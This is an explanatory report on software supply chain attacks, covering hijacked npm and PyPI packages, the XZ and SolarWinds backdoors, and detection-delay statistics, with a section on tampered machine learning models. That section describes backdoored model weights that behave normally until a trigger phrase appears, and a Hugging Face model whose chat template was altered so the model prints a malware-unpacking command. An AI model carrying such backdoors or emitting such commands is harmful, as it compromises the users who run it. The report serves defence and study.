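# Detecting and responding to compromised software supply chains and tampered machine learning artefacts

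## Software supply chains, their compromise and shared machine learning artefacts

A software supply chain is the path that a program takes from its developers to its users. It includes the code the developers wrote, the code they borrowed, the machines that turn both into a finished product, and the servers that deliver it. A supply chain compromise is an attack that alters software somewhere on this path, so that users install the altered version themselves, often as a routine update. A single alteration can reach many victims. In 2017, Russian hackers targeting Ukraine spread malware through a tax accounting program popular there. The malware, later known as NotPetya, disrupted shipping, finance and healthcare around the world.

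That example comes from *Defending Against Software Supply Chain Attacks* (2021), a guide from CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency. The guide defines the attack narrowly, as an intruder entering a vendor's network and planting malicious code before the vendor ships its product. This fits companies that sell software better than it fits volunteers who give it away. The Cloud Native Computing Foundation (CNCF), an industry body for open-source software, defines it more widely in *Software Supply Chain Best Practices v2*, as an attack on any of the materials or processes used to produce software. The wider definition can also cover shared machine learning models.

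### How developers assemble software

Most developers build their programs partly from packages, which are bundles of reusable code that other people maintain. The packages a program needs are its dependencies. Most packages come from a registry, a public service from which developers download them. The npm registry, for JavaScript, held over 3.5 million packages in July 2025, according to *Detecting and Characterizing Low and No Functionality Packages in the NPM Ecosystem* (2025). *CHASE* (2026) counts nearly 640,000 on PyPI, the Python registry. To publish on PyPI, a person only has to register and verify an email address, according to *PyPitfall* (2025). The people who publish and look after a package are its maintainers. Some packages have a single, unpaid maintainer.

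Packages have dependencies too, so a developer who picks one package may install dozens. Arafat (2025), in *How Deep Does Your Dependency Tree Go?*, traced all the dependencies of 50 popular projects in each of ten programming ecosystems. The npm projects named 30.9 packages on average and pulled in another 52.8 indirectly, counting tools that only the projects' own developers use. On Maven Central, the main registry for Java, the figures were 5.4 and 74.9; on PyPI they were 4.2 and 6.1. The counts varied widely between projects, and popular packages do not represent everyday applications. Even so, a typical npm user in this sample was trusting more outside packages than the project file listed.

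Developers rarely require one exact version of a dependency. Under semantic versioning, the convention npm recommends, each version has three numbers. The first goes up when a change breaks existing code, the second when a feature is added, and the third when a bug is fixed. Developers can use these numbers to specify a range of acceptable versions. For example, ^1.0.4 accepts any later release whose first number is 1, while ~1.0.4 accepts only later releases that start with 1.0. A fresh installation may therefore include a new release that nobody on the project decided to adopt.

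Tanaka, Tsuchida and colleagues (2026) report from earlier research, in *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects*, that most declared dependencies use ranges of this sort. Update bots make projects adopt new releases even faster. Dependabot, from the code-hosting company GitHub, watches for new releases and proposes them to a project as ready-made changes. In one study that Tanaka and colleagues cite, 56.2% of the checking schedules in Dependabot settings were daily, and other automation accepted 8.17% of the bot's proposals. Version ranges and update bots are meant to deliver fixes quickly, but they deliver malicious releases just as quickly.

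Lock files offer partial protection against malicious updates. Debian's *package-locks*, a copy of npm's own manual, explains the need for them with three packages. If A depends on B and B depends on C, A's author can fix the version of B and still receive a new version of C, because B's file sets the range of versions allowed for C. A lock file records the exact version of every direct and indirect dependency, so that later installations use the same versions. These are the versions that were current when somebody created or refreshed the file, and they could include a malicious release.

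A lock file, such as npm's *package-lock.json*, records a hash beside each version. The hash is a short string computed from the package's contents. Any change to the contents produces a different string, so a matching hash shows that two people hold the same file, but not that the file is safe. With a digital signature, the holder of a private key signs the file, and anyone with the matching public key can check who signed it and whether it has changed since. However, an attacker who breaks into the signing system, or into an account with access to it, can put a valid signature on malicious code.

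Source code must be built before most users can run it. Many projects use an automated build system, which developers call "continuous integration" (CI), to compile and test the code after each change and often to publish the result. *A Difference Without a Distinction* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) describes two ways a release can reach a registry. A maintainer can upload it by hand, or the build system can publish it for the project and attach provenance, a signed record of which source code and build process produced the release. Build systems are worth attacking because they often hold secrets, such as passwords, keys and access tokens. GitHub reports that in recent campaigns, attackers compromised a single project, stole the secrets they could reach and used them to publish malware from other projects.

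Install scripts are commands that a package runs on the user's machine during installation, for instance to compile a component. For years npm ran them automatically for every dependency, direct or indirect, although very few packages need them, according to *npm's defaults are bad* (2026). Version 12, released in July 2026, runs them only if the developer has approved them, according to GitHub's *npm install-time security and GAT bypass2fa deprecation* (2026). The old default helped attackers because their code ran before anyone had used the package. PyPI has had the same problem. *Cutting the Gordian Knot* (2026) reports that a new detection tool found 219 previously unknown malicious packages there; 94.4% of the malicious packages attacked during installation, and another 4.2% when a program first loaded them. Those shares describe what one tool detected, so they may understate how many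 packages attack later.

### Four ways in

Attackers can compromise the machines on which a vendor builds its product. At SolarWinds, a maker of network management software, intruders reached the build server and inserted a backdoor, a hidden means of access, which customers then received in routine updates. Developers may find nothing wrong in their source code after such an attack, because the alteration happens later, during the build. Attackers also target the build systems of open-source projects. *CHASE* reports that in December 2024 attackers exploited a flaw in the automated workflow of ultralytics, a package for detecting objects in images, and shipped a version that mined cryptocurrency on users' machines.

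A more direct method is to steal a maintainer's account. In October 2021 an attacker took over the npm account behind ua-parser-js, a package with more than seven million weekly downloads, and published malicious versions of it, according to CNCF's *Compromise of NPM package ua-parser-js*. This is called a hijacked package, because the malicious release appears under the genuine package's name. Attackers still use the method regularly. On 31 March 2026 they used it against axios, a widely used package for making web requests. In November 2026 attackers used compromised maintainer accounts to publish malicious releases of bee-js and Swarm Desktop, according to Socket's *Malicious bee-js npm Release and Swarm Desktop Releases Deliver SleepyDuck Ethereum C2* (2026). An attacker may not need the whole account. In six of the twelve stolen-credential incidents that Santos-Grueiro reconstructed,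 the attacker held only a publishing token, a string of characters that lets a program upload releases.

Some attackers earn access to a software project by contributing to it. Starting in 2021, somebody using the name Jia Tan sent useful improvements to XZ Utils, a compression tool for Linux systems. According to the reconstruction in *On the critical path to implant backdoors* (2024), Jia Tan had gained the right to change the code directly by about December 2022. A release with a backdoor followed in February 2024.

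The easiest method requires no access to anybody else's project. An attacker publishes a look-alike package under a name that a developer might type by mistake or misread. In 2018 researchers found twelve malicious libraries on PyPI, including "diango", "djago" and "dajngo", which targeted people looking for the popular web framework django. These copies did everything the original did, so victims had little reason to suspect them, but they let the attacker control the victim's machine remotely. Look-alike names were also the most common trick among the packages in *Cutting the Gordian Knot*.

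CNCF's *Types of Supply Chain Compromise* uses a broader category, "malicious maintainer", which covers both stolen accounts and newcomers who turn on a project after gaining responsibility for it. The distinction matters for detection because a stolen account has a rightful owner who may notice and raise the alarm, as happened with ua-parser-js. Jia Tan's account had no other owner who could do so. Some cases fit none of the four ways in. For example, the long-standing maintainers of the npm packages colors and node-ipc sabotaged their own work as a protest. Real attacks also combine methods, as when an attacker exploits a flaw in one project's build system to steal a token and then uses it to hijack another project.

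### Payloads and vulnerabilities

The payload is the part of a malicious release that does the harm, for example by stealing secrets or opening a backdoor. A vulnerability is a mistake in legitimate code that an attacker might later exploit. People often discuss the two together. For example, CNCF lists Log4j, a Java logging library with a severe accidental flaw, alongside NotPetya and SolarWinds as evidence of what supply chain attacks can do.

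Vulnerabilities and malicious releases call for nearly opposite responses. The usual remedy for a vulnerability is to install the newest release as soon as possible. When the newest release carries a malicious payload, the people who update fastest are the ones harmed, and a later fix will not recover what the payload has already stolen.

One attack can involve both software and a shared machine learning artefact. *Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard* (Mascellino, July 2026) reported three flaws in diffusers, a software library for running image-generating models. A malicious model repository could use them to run code on any machine that loaded it. The flaws were accidental, but a repository built to exploit them would be an attack.

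Malicious changes differ from careless mistakes in intent, which code does not always reveal. *Closing the Chain* (2025) reports that before the XZ backdoor, Jia Tan replaced a safe printing function in another project, libarchive, with an unsafe one. A careless programmer could have made the same edit, and it looks deliberate mainly because of what Jia Tan did afterwards.

### The sequence of events

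Accounts of a compromise are easier to compare when they use the same milestones.

| Event | What happens |
|---|---|
| Intrusion | The attacker gains the means to alter or publish a release, such as a build server, an account or a maintainer's role. For a look-alike package, a new registry account is enough. |
| Publication | The malicious release becomes available for download. |
| First installation | A person or an automated system installs it. |
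| Activation | The payload runs. |
| First suspicion | Somebody notices that something is odd. |
| Confirmation | A maintainer, vendor or researcher establishes that the release is malicious. |
| Takedown | The registry or vendor removes the release. |
| Public advisory | A notice names the affected versions and tells users what to do. |
| Cleanup | Users remove the release, replace secrets that it may have stolen and look for anything it left behind. |

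The time between these events varies widely. Malicious code in an install script activates within moments of installation. But one package that stole credentials for Amazon's cloud service was on PyPI from March 2021 until researchers discovered it in November 2024, after 37,100 downloads.

The order is not fixed either. The axios attacker published a clean version of a helper package eighteen hours before the one with the payload, so the date on which a package first appeared can mislead an investigator. Takedown sometimes comes before the public advisory, because an early warning would also reach the attacker. *Cutting the Gordian Knot* disclosed nothing about the packages it had found until they had been taken down. The timeline in *Wolves in the Repository* (2025) shows that the Linux distribution Debian went back to an older version of XZ on 28 March 2024, a day before Freund (2024)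 published the warning *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise*.

Cleanup tends to take the longest. CISA points out that organisations rarely control their whole supply chain and have no authority to make every supplier act promptly.

### Models, weights and datasets

Machine learning has its own supply chain. A trained model consists mostly of weights, the numbers that training adjusts until the model produces useful output; a large language model has billions of them. The weights come with other files, including a tokenizer that splits text into the units the model processes, a configuration file that describes how the parts fit together and, for some models, program code. Developers also share datasets, the collections of text, images or other examples from which models learn. The weights, their accompanying files and the datasets are all machine learning artefacts.

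Model hubs do for these artefacts roughly what registries do for packages. In *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, Düzgün (2026) counted 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face, the best-known hub. Developers download a model by name, often train it further and then publish the new version. Others may build on that version, so a tampered model can have other models derived from it, much as a tampered package can have software that depends on it.

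A model repository can do harm by carrying malicious code. Some model files can make a computer run commands when a program loads them, so an attacker can use a model to deliver an ordinary payload that steals secrets or opens a backdoor. Düzgün scanned every public model repository on Hugging Face and found five malicious models, with 2,428 downloads in total. That is a tiny share of the repositories, though the scan could count only the models it recognised as malicious.

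A model can also be harmful when its files contain no malicious code, because its weights determine how it responds to input. A backdoored model behaves normally until a chosen trigger, such as a particular phrase, appears in a prompt. Changing a model's behaviour through its weights is common. In July 2026, Hugging Face hosted more than 6,500 models labelled as having had their safety restrictions removed, according to *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026). These models are not backdoored in this sense, because their publishers disclosed the change, but a publisher who wanted to deceive people would omit the label.

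Hashes and signatures work equally well on code and weights, since both are files, but inspecting weights is not like inspecting code. An analyst can eventually find the lines in a malicious package that steal a password, but nobody can read billions of weights that way. Malware scanners that look for code don't help either, because weights contain no code.

Some attacks fall between the two, using ordinary malware but relying on the model's output to get it running. In the main campaign that Düzgün describes, the attacker hid a Windows remote-control program at the end of the model file. Later the attacker altered the chat template, the text that the software wraps around every prompt, so that the model would print the command that unpacks the hidden program.

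## Detection delay: what it measures and how long it usually is

Published estimates of how long malicious packages last range from about three hours to seven months. The estimates cover different kinds of attack and use different start and end points.

### When the clock starts and stops

Five moments matter in the life of a malicious release.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| t0 | The attacker publishes the release. |
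| t1 | Somebody reports it to the registry or the maintainer. |
| t2 | The public learns that the release is malicious, or the vendor confirms it. |
| t3 | The registry or vendor removes the release. |
| t4 | The last affected machine is clean. |

Detection delay runs from t0 to t2, and time online runs from t0 to t3. In the axios hijack of March 2026, the first community reports appeared around 02:00 UTC and the malicious versions were gone by 03:29, according to rfxn's *axios npm supply chain attack*. People could therefore still install the malicious releases for up to an hour and a half after the first reports. Time online is shorter than detection delay when takedown comes before the public advisory.

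Dwell time is measured for an organisation rather than a release, from when an intruder gets into the organisation's systems to when somebody discovers the intrusion. At a vendor it can start well before t0, because an intruder who wants to alter a product must first reach the build server. At SolarWinds it lasted more than a year. Each customer's dwell time starts only after t0, when the malicious release lets the intruder in, so one compromise can produce thousands of different dwell times.

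The tail is the period from t3 to t4. A registry can stop serving a release, but it cannot remove it from machines that already have it. In *Towards Measuring Supply Chain Attacks on Package Managers for Interpreted Languages*, Duan, Alrawi and colleagues (2020) looked for evidence of this tail by searching an internet provider's records of its customers' domain name lookups for domains that known payloads contact. An attacker hijacked rest-client, a popular Ruby package, in August 2019, and the registry removed the malicious release the same month. The payload's domain had ten lookups in August and almost none in September. Lookups for the malicious package AndroidAudioRecorder continued until the records ended in September 2019, although the package had been removed in December 2018. Nobody had issued a public advisory, so the victims may never have known. A lookup does not prove an infection,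 and one provider's records cover only part of the internet, but a tail of nine months is plausible when nobody warns the users.

Malicious code can also remain in other software after its takedown. *Backstabber's Knife Collection* (Ohm, Plate and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of eslint-config-airbnb-standard, an npm package that bundled a hijacked release of eslint-scope. The bundle came out a day after the hijack became public, so its detection delay was minus one day. Mirrors, which are copies of a registry on other servers, may also keep malware longer than the registry does, according to PyPI's *Inbound Malware Volume Report*.

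### Why installations matter more than days

A long delay does little damage if hardly anybody installs the release. What counts is the number of installations while it is online, which is the sum of the installations in each hour:

N = r(1) + r(2) + … + r(T)

Here r(1) is the number of installations in the first hour after t0, r(2) is the number in the second, and T is the time online in hours. Expected harm is roughly N × p × c, where p is the chance that an installation gives the attacker something of value and c is the average loss when it does.

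In a hypothetical example, an attacker hijacks a popular package. The malicious release gets 10,000 installations an hour and the registry removes it after three hours, so N is 30,000. A second malicious package, a look-alike, gets two installations an hour and stays online for 400 days (9,600 hours), so N is 19,200. If p and c are the same for both, the three-hour compromise does about one and a half times as much harm as the 400-day one. Removing each an hour earlier would prevent 10,000 installations of the first and two of the second.

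In practice, installation rates vary. Suppose installations of the first package rose from 4,000 in the first hour to 10,000 in the second and 16,000 in the third as update bots picked up the release. The total would still be 30,000, but removing the package an hour earlier would now prevent 16,000 of them.

Hijacking one of the most popular packages could lead to many more malicious downloads. Santos-Grueiro reports that semver, an npm package that compares version numbers, has 1,005,347,492 downloads a week, or about six million an hour. Most of these would not fetch a new release straight away, because version ranges and lock files can keep people on an old version for a long time. Semver's most-downloaded version, for example, dates from July 2023. But if an attacker hijacked semver and only one download in a thousand fetched the malicious version, that would still be about 6,000 copies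 an hour.

The other two factors, p and c, can matter as much as N. In September 2025 attackers hijacked several very popular npm packages. Security researchers told Krebs on Security (2025) that the outcome could have been much worse, because the response took only hours and the payload targeted only cryptocurrency. In late August, other attackers had compromised nx, a development toolkit with as many as six million weekly downloads. Their payload searched each machine for authentication tokens, which can give access to more accounts and packages, so the loss per victim could be far higher.

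Nobody can observe N directly, so researchers use download counts, which probably overstate it. Duan and colleagues warn that automated build systems inflate the counts by downloading the same package repeatedly. Datadog Security Labs counted at least 2,240 downloads for the packages in an npm campaign it calls MUT-4831, but attributed many of them to programs that copy everything on the registry. Some of the downloads came after npm had replaced the packages with empty placeholders.

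### What researchers have measured

Ohm and colleagues built one of the first careful collections of malicious packages. In 2019 they identified 469 such packages from a vulnerability database, advisories and research blogs. The registries had already deleted most of them, so the team looked for copies on old mirrors and in archives. They obtained 174, all published between November 2015 and November 2019. For each one they took the upload date from Libraries.io, a service that tracks new releases, and the disclosure date from the advisory or public report.

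The median delay was 67 days, but a minority of packages with much longer delays raised the average to 209. The longest delay was 1,216 days, for rpc-websocket, an abandoned npm package that somebody had taken over. Ohm and colleagues describe these figures as the time a package is "available", but they measured detection delay, which ends when an advisory is published. The packages could have been online for a shorter or longer time.

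The 174 packages are also far from independent observations, because the team found that 157 of them belonged to 21 clusters whose members shared malicious code or depended on one another. The largest cluster had 36 packages. Once a researcher recognises one member of a cluster, the others are easy to find, so one discovery can determine the delay recorded for many packages. For example, a package called jeilyfish, which fetched a script that stole login keys from Windows machines, appeared on PyPI on 11 December 2018. Nobody reported it until 12 December 2019, after the attacker had published a second package that depended on it. That discovery gave jeilyfish a delay of 366 days and the second package a delay of 13 days.

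Duan and colleagues studied a larger set of 651 malicious packages from npm, PyPI and RubyGems, the main registry for Ruby, and found that 20% had stayed online for more than 400 days and had more than 1,000 downloads. They blamed the registries' lack of checks. As of August 2019, none of the three had announced automated scanning or manual review, and all relied on outsiders to report malware. However, the team counted some fairly mild behaviour as malicious. About three quarters of the packages that stole data took only less sensitive details, such as usernames and network addresses, and people have less reason to notice or report such theft.

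Times are much shorter for hijacks of popular packages. Santos-Grueiro's collection of 12 stolen-credential incidents from 2018 to 2026 covers 41 malicious releases of 15 packages. The median release was online for 3.1 hours and the longest known time was 2.5 days; 36 of the 41 were removed within a day. The collection includes only incidents with an advisory or post-mortem that named the malicious versions and attributed the attack to stolen credentials. Some of the removal times are upper bounds, so the true times may be shorter, and one release has no known removal time. Two of the incidents account for 17 of the 41 releases, so the median describes a typical release in this collection more than a typical attack.

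JFrog's *N-Day Hijack* (2023) covers a handful of well-known cases from 2021 and 2022, in which detection took between a few hours and eight days. The hijacks of the npm packages ua-parser-js and coa were detected fastest. The sabotage of colors and faker, whose developer added an endless loop that broke thousands of projects, took two days to detect. A malicious dependency of PyTorch went undetected for five days from 25 December 2022 and was downloaded more than 3,000 times. The sabotage of node-ipc took eight days to detect. Its payload overwrote files only on machines with Russian or Belarusian IP addresses, so most users would have seen nothing wrong. JFrog picked these cases by hand and sells a product that holds back new releases, so they are more useful as illustrations than as a measurement of detection delay.

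Tassio (2026), a doctoral student at the University of Kansas, took a broader approach in a conference talk in October 2026. The talk combined detection dates from the GitHub Advisory Database, a public list of vulnerabilities and malicious packages, with npm download figures to account for popularity. This comes closer to measuring harm than a plain average of delays, which counts a package with ten users as much as one with ten million. Based on the result, Tassio recommends waiting eight days before installing a new release.

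PyPI's figures from 2023 are much shorter still, but they measure a different interval, from t1, when a report reaches the registry, to the administrators' last reply. They therefore leave out the time before anybody noticed the package. PyPI used 1,303 email threads that had arrived by mid-August 2023. Most responses took less than about eight hours, and almost all came within a few days. The calculation excluded threads with more than four messages and seven responses that had taken over 14 days, so it probably understates how long the slowest responses took.

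In September 2023 PyPI moved the reports to a shared inbox, where administrators could assign and close them. Four people, most of them volunteers, were handling all the reports. In the two weeks before the change, 68% of 59 conversations were answered within an hour and 10% took more than 12 hours. Of the first 31 conversations after it, 80% were answered within an hour and all within 12 hours. The share answered within 15 minutes fell from 53% to 40%. These samples are small, and the clearest gain is the absence of waits longer than 12 hours.

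PyPI's figures suggest that the long delays of that period came mostly from the wait between t0 and t1. If a package stays up for 200 days and the registry acts within eight hours of the first report, the response accounts for less than 0.2% of the time online. Response speed matters much more for a hijack that lasts three hours in total.

### Why the figures differ so much

Ohm's median delay is 67 days and Santos-Grueiro's is 3.1 hours, a difference of a factor of about 500. Comparing Ohm's average with Santos-Grueiro's median exaggerates the difference by a further factor of three. The choice of endpoint cannot explain the gap between the medians unless advisories routinely came out months after the registries had removed the packages.

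The kind of package probably explains most of the difference between the studies. Look-alikes made up 61% of the packages in Ohm's collection and were also the most common type in Duan's. They start with no users, and people who install one by mistake may never realise it. Santos-Grueiro studied existing packages with real maintainers and, in many cases, millions of users. In Duan and colleagues' data, malicious packages with more downloads also tended to stay online for fewer days. They suggest this is because more people have the chance to spot the problem.

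This means that T in the formula is usually lower when r is higher. An attacker who reaches many people tends to have less time. Duan and colleagues describe hijackers who put the payload in an older version of a package rather than the newest, and suspect they accepted fewer victims in return for a lower risk of discovery.

The studies also cover different years. Registries and security companies now scan new packages far more than they did in 2019, which should have shortened delays. But the kind of package seems to matter more than the date. The rest-client hijack was over within a month in 2019, before the three registries had announced any scanning. In 2025, ten malicious npm packages with 9,900 downloads in total were available from early July and still online on 28 October, according to heise online's *Infostealer for Windows, macOS and Linux found in ten packages on npm*. SecurityWeek's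 *136 NPM Packages Delivering Infostealers Downloaded 100,000 Times* describes a second operation, which began in August 2025 and involved 126 packages. The MUT-4831 packages lasted about two weeks. These are only a few cases, but they show that obscure packages can still survive for weeks or months.

Popularity does not guarantee quick detection. In 2017 the official website of CCleaner, a maintenance tool for Windows, offered a malicious version for more than a month. Ohm and colleagues put the downloads at around 2.3 million. Users received a finished program and had no source code to compare it with. The XZ backdoor, in a tool that almost every Linux system uses, also lasted at least four weeks. The package with the longest delay in Ohm's collection, rpc-websocket, was a takeover of an existing package. Its original maintainer had left, so nobody had a particular reason to look at the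 new releases.

### MALFEX and the long tail

In autumn 2026, researchers exposed an npm campaign that had been running for three years. The security companies CloudSEK and Checkmarx named it MALFEX and believe one attacker was behind it, according to The Hacker News' *Eight Malicious npm Packages Downloaded 40,767 Times Deliver Overlord RAT and Stealer* (2026). The attacker appears to have published 12 packages since August 2023, and researchers have flagged eight as malicious. Some of the eight gave the attacker remote control of Windows machines. Others led to a program that stole data from browsers, messaging apps and cryptocurrency wallets.

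Ahmed (2026), in *MALFEX npm Attack Spreads Windows RAT, Steals Discord and Browser Data*, reported CloudSEK's findings on 30 September 2026, a little over three years after the campaign began. This interval is the age of the whole campaign, and individual packages had shorter detection delays. Five of the eight packages were offline by early October, and somebody may have caught some of them much earlier.

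One package, function-flag, accounted for 37,419 of the 40,767 downloads. The attacker first published it in July 2024 and released the latest version on 4 August 2025. Each version fetched its payload from a different location. If nobody recognised the package as malicious before September 2026, the detection delay was 422 days for the latest version and at least 26 months for the first. The project's description openly credited a "Malfex team" and named its owner.

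Takedown also lagged behind detection. On 7 October, a week after Ahmed's article, The Hacker News listed function-flag and two other MALFEX packages as still live on npm. One of those other two, function-color, contained no payload of its own, so inspecting its files alone would have revealed nothing malicious. It named function-flag as a dependency, so anyone who installed it received both.

Downloads of function-flag averaged about 46 a day, or two an hour, much like the look-alike in the worked example. There were probably fewer real installations. The most popular package in the MUT-4831 campaign had 503 downloads in about two weeks, or about 36 a day, and Datadog attributed many of that campaign's downloads to automated copying. If function-flag drew similar traffic, it may have infected far fewer machines than it had downloads. Low traffic would also help explain why it lasted so long.

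Other operations have lasted about as long as MALFEX. Another attacker stole source code and configuration files from cryptocurrency developers through npm, and Checkmarx linked that attacker to malicious activity going back to 2021. The PyPI package that stole Amazon cloud credentials went undiscovered for more than three and a half years.

### The compromises nobody has found

All these studies include only discovered compromises. A malicious release from 2026 that takes two years to find cannot appear in any dataset before 2028. The slowest cases are therefore missing from the most recent years. This effect, called right truncation, makes recent delays look shorter than they are.

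Suppose attackers publish 100 malicious packages every year, and defenders always find 60 of them after two days and the other 40 after 500 days. At the end of 2026, a researcher sorts the known cases by year of publication. All 100 packages from 2024 are known, and their mean delay is 201 days. Only the 60 quick cases from 2026 are known, and their mean delay is two days. Detection appears to have become a hundred times faster, but it has not improved, and 40 malicious packages from 2026 are still online. The median would not reveal the problem, because it is two days in both years.

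The same distortion may affect the differences between registries in Ohm's data. Ohm and colleagues report that RubyGems tended to detect malicious packages sooner than npm and PyPI. But they also note a surge of malicious RubyGems packages in 2019, and their last update was in January 2020, so a package from 2019 could not have a recorded delay of much more than a year. RubyGems may really have been quicker, but its packages had also had less time to go undetected.

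Santos-Grueiro's maximum of 2.5 days needs the same caution, because it is the longest known time among hijacks that victims or researchers had documented. The 12 incidents would not include a hijack in which somebody quietly used a stolen token on a little-known package and nobody has yet noticed the attack. Hijacks of packages with millions of users are much less likely to stay hidden, so the short median is more reliable for those than for hijacks in general.

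Delays calculated from advisories alone leave out some known compromises. The GitHub Advisory Database has no malware advisory for two of Santos-Grueiro's 12 incidents, @rspack/core and posthog-node. @rspack/core is one of only two packages in the study with a malicious release that was not shown to be gone within a day, so an advisory-based study would miss one of the slower hijacks. Advisories also did not cover all of the malicious packages in MALFEX, according to eSecurity Planet's *Malicious npm Packages Hit 40,000 Downloads as Advisory Gaps Persist* (2026).

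The bias can run in either direction. Ohm and colleagues could obtain 90% of the known malicious packages from RubyGems but only 29% of those from npm. Mirrors have little time to copy a package that a registry deletes within hours, so short-lived packages were probably harder to recover. This would make 209 days too high an average for the 469 packages known at the time. The same reasoning does not cover packages that nobody had found.

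Searching for malware directly gives some idea of how many malicious packages might go unreported. When Duan and colleagues began tracking attacks in 2018, the known cases came mainly from users and researchers who happened to report them. The team collected 312 of these, then scanned more than a million packages with fairly ordinary analysis tools and found another 339 that nobody had reported. The registries confirmed and removed 278 of the 339, including three with more than 100,000 downloads each.

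## SolarWinds: a compromise that lasted more than a year

SolarWinds makes Orion, a program that organisations use to monitor and manage their computer networks. In 2020 attackers planted a backdoor in Orion, and up to 18,000 customers downloaded it in official updates. Hijacks of popular npm packages usually end within hours or days, but this compromise went undetected for about nine months after the first malicious update, even though the victims included security companies and government agencies.

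### From first access to disclosure

A month after learning of the attack, SolarWinds published a timeline. The earliest suspicious activity its investigators had found dated from September 2019. The October 2019 release of Orion contained changes that seemed to test whether code the attackers inserted on the build system would reach the finished product. At the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Open Hearing* (2021), Kevin Mandia, chief executive of the security company FireEye, described this as a dry run with harmless code.

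From 20 February 2020 the attackers inserted a working backdoor, which FireEye later named SUNBURST. SolarWinds' new chief executive told the Senate in *Written Testimony of Sudhakar Ramakrishna* (Ramakrishna, 2021) that customers received it in three versions of Orion released between March and June. In June the attackers, still unnoticed, removed their code from SolarWinds' systems. Later releases were clean, but customers who had installed an affected version still had the backdoor.

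SolarWinds' *An Investigative Update of the Cyberattack*, from May 2021, moved the start of the intrusion back to January 2019 or earlier. The attackers had stolen passwords and explored the company's development systems and email for at least nine months before the October test. They read some employees' email and moved files that probably contained source code. SolarWinds never established how they got in. It thought the most likely explanations were an unknown flaw in another company's product, password guessing, or a message that tricked an employee.

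FireEye told SolarWinds about the backdoor on 12 December 2020. The length of the compromise up to that date depends on which event marks its start. Some rows in the table give a range because only the month is known.

| Starting point | Date | Time until 12 December 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers already inside SolarWinds | January 2019 or earlier | At least 681 days |
| First suspicious activity in the original timeline | September 2019 | 439 to 468 days |
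| Test of the build system | October 2019 | 408 to 438 days |
| Backdoor goes into builds | 20 February 2020 | 296 days |
| SolarWinds' signature on a malicious update | 24 March 2020 | 263 days |
| Attackers remove their code | June 2020 | 165 to 194 days |

The detection delay for the update signed on 24 March was at most 263 days, because customers could not have received it before then. The often-used figure of 296 days counts from February, before any customer had received the backdoor. The dwell time at SolarWinds itself was 681 days, and for more than a year of that period customers had no malicious release to find.

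Officials have given very different figures for how long the compromise lasted. At the Senate hearing, Marco Rubio, the committee's vice chairman, spoke of five to six months, or perhaps closer to a year. Paul Nakasone, then director of the National Security Agency (NSA), said that defenders had exposed and stopped the operation in less than a year, according to Dark Reading's *Mandia Alerted NSA on FireEye's SolarWinds Breach* (2021). Nakasone's figure is correct for the backdoor, but the intrusion at SolarWinds lasted nearly two years.

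### Why it stayed hidden

The attackers inserted the backdoor while Orion was being built. They never changed the source code repository, so SolarWinds' developers could not have found the backdoor by reading the code there. CrowdStrike's *SUNSPOT* describes the tool of the same name that the attackers put on the build server. The tool waited for a build of Orion to begin, replaced one source file with a version containing the backdoor, and restored the original when the build had finished.

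The attackers also took care not to break the build, since a failure would have sent developers looking for the cause. Before replacing the file, the tool checked that it was exactly the expected version. The inserted code suppressed compiler warnings that might have appeared in the build records. CrowdStrike concluded that the attackers had put a lot of effort into staying hidden from SolarWinds' developers.

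The finished file carried a valid SolarWinds signature, so customers who checked it had no reason to suspect it. Rubio called this the most insidious part of the operation, because it exploited the standard advice to verify updates and install them promptly.

Once installed, the backdoor did nothing for 12 to 14 days, according to FireEye's *Highly Evasive Attacker Leverages SolarWinds Supply Chain to Compromise Multiple Global Victims* (2020). A customer who tested the update for a week would have seen Orion behaving normally. The backdoor then checked that the machine belonged to an organisation's network and looked for security and analysis software. If it found certain programs, it stopped and tried again later. It also disabled some security services.

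The backdoor also disguised its network traffic as that of the Orion Improvement Program, a legitimate SolarWinds feature, so an administrator looking at the network would have seen a SolarWinds product apparently sending routine data about itself. It stored the data it collected in Orion's own configuration files.

To move from Orion to other parts of a victim's network, the attackers preferred to log in with real employees' credentials. They used servers in the victim's country and gave them names copied from the victim's machines. Once they could log in normally, they often deleted the backdoor. In many cases they used separate servers for each victim, so a suspicious address that one organisation found might not help another. Mandia told Dark Reading that the use of American addresses had hidden the attackers from the NSA, which watches foreign networks.

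### Why so few customers were exploited

SolarWinds says that up to 18,000 customers downloaded an affected version, and estimates that the attackers hacked fewer than 100 of them through the backdoor. The 18,000 figure is often wrongly quoted as the number of organisations hacked.

The company explains the difference by saying that some customers downloaded the update but never installed it, while others installed it on servers without internet access, where the backdoor could not contact the attackers. Among the remaining customers, it says, only a very small proportion had servers that communicated with the attackers' control server. SolarWinds based this last finding on a sample of domain name lookups, the requests computers make to find a server's address.

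The attackers also used those lookups to choose their targets. Each request included a coded form of the victim's network name, so the attackers could see which organisations had installed the backdoor. If an organisation interested them, the reply directed the backdoor to a control server; otherwise, the reply could make it shut down.

Official counts are similar to the company's. SecurityWeek reported that the US government had identified about 100 companies and nine federal agencies that the attackers had targeted, after early reports of more than 250 organisations. The government's count makes SolarWinds' estimate credible, even though the company had an obvious interest in a low figure. The two counts may not cover quite the same victims, because investigators also found organisations that the attackers had breached without using SolarWinds' products.

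If 100 of 18,000 customers were exploited, the rate was about one in 180. In the formula for expected harm, N was large and p was small, but c could be very large because the attackers chose their victims, picking government departments and technology companies. According to TechTarget, Microsoft disclosed on 31 December 2020 that somebody had used one of its internal accounts to view source code.

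This selectivity probably helped the compromise last. Compromises of popular software are usually detected quickly because many users can notice them. For example, thousands of people might notice an npm payload that steals passwords from every machine it runs on. The Orion backdoor did very little at most customers, so most of the 18,000 were in no position to raise the alarm.

### Warnings that nobody traced to Orion's updates

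SolarWinds later reviewed its customer support records and found two incidents from before December 2020 that it believed might be connected to the backdoor. It had investigated one of them with the customer and two outside security companies, but they found neither the cause of the suspicious activity nor the malicious code in Orion. The other incident came in November 2020, and SolarWinds did not find the backdoor then either.

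According to the US Securities and Exchange Commission's *SolarWinds Corporation and Timothy G. Brown*, Brown, a senior security executive at SolarWinds, was investigating an attack on a customer in June 2020. He found it "very concerning" that Orion might be part of the attacker's plans. The Commission, which regulates what companies tell investors, made this allegation in a complaint that was never tested at trial. The customer may have been the one in the earlier of SolarWinds' two incidents, but the company did not name the customers.

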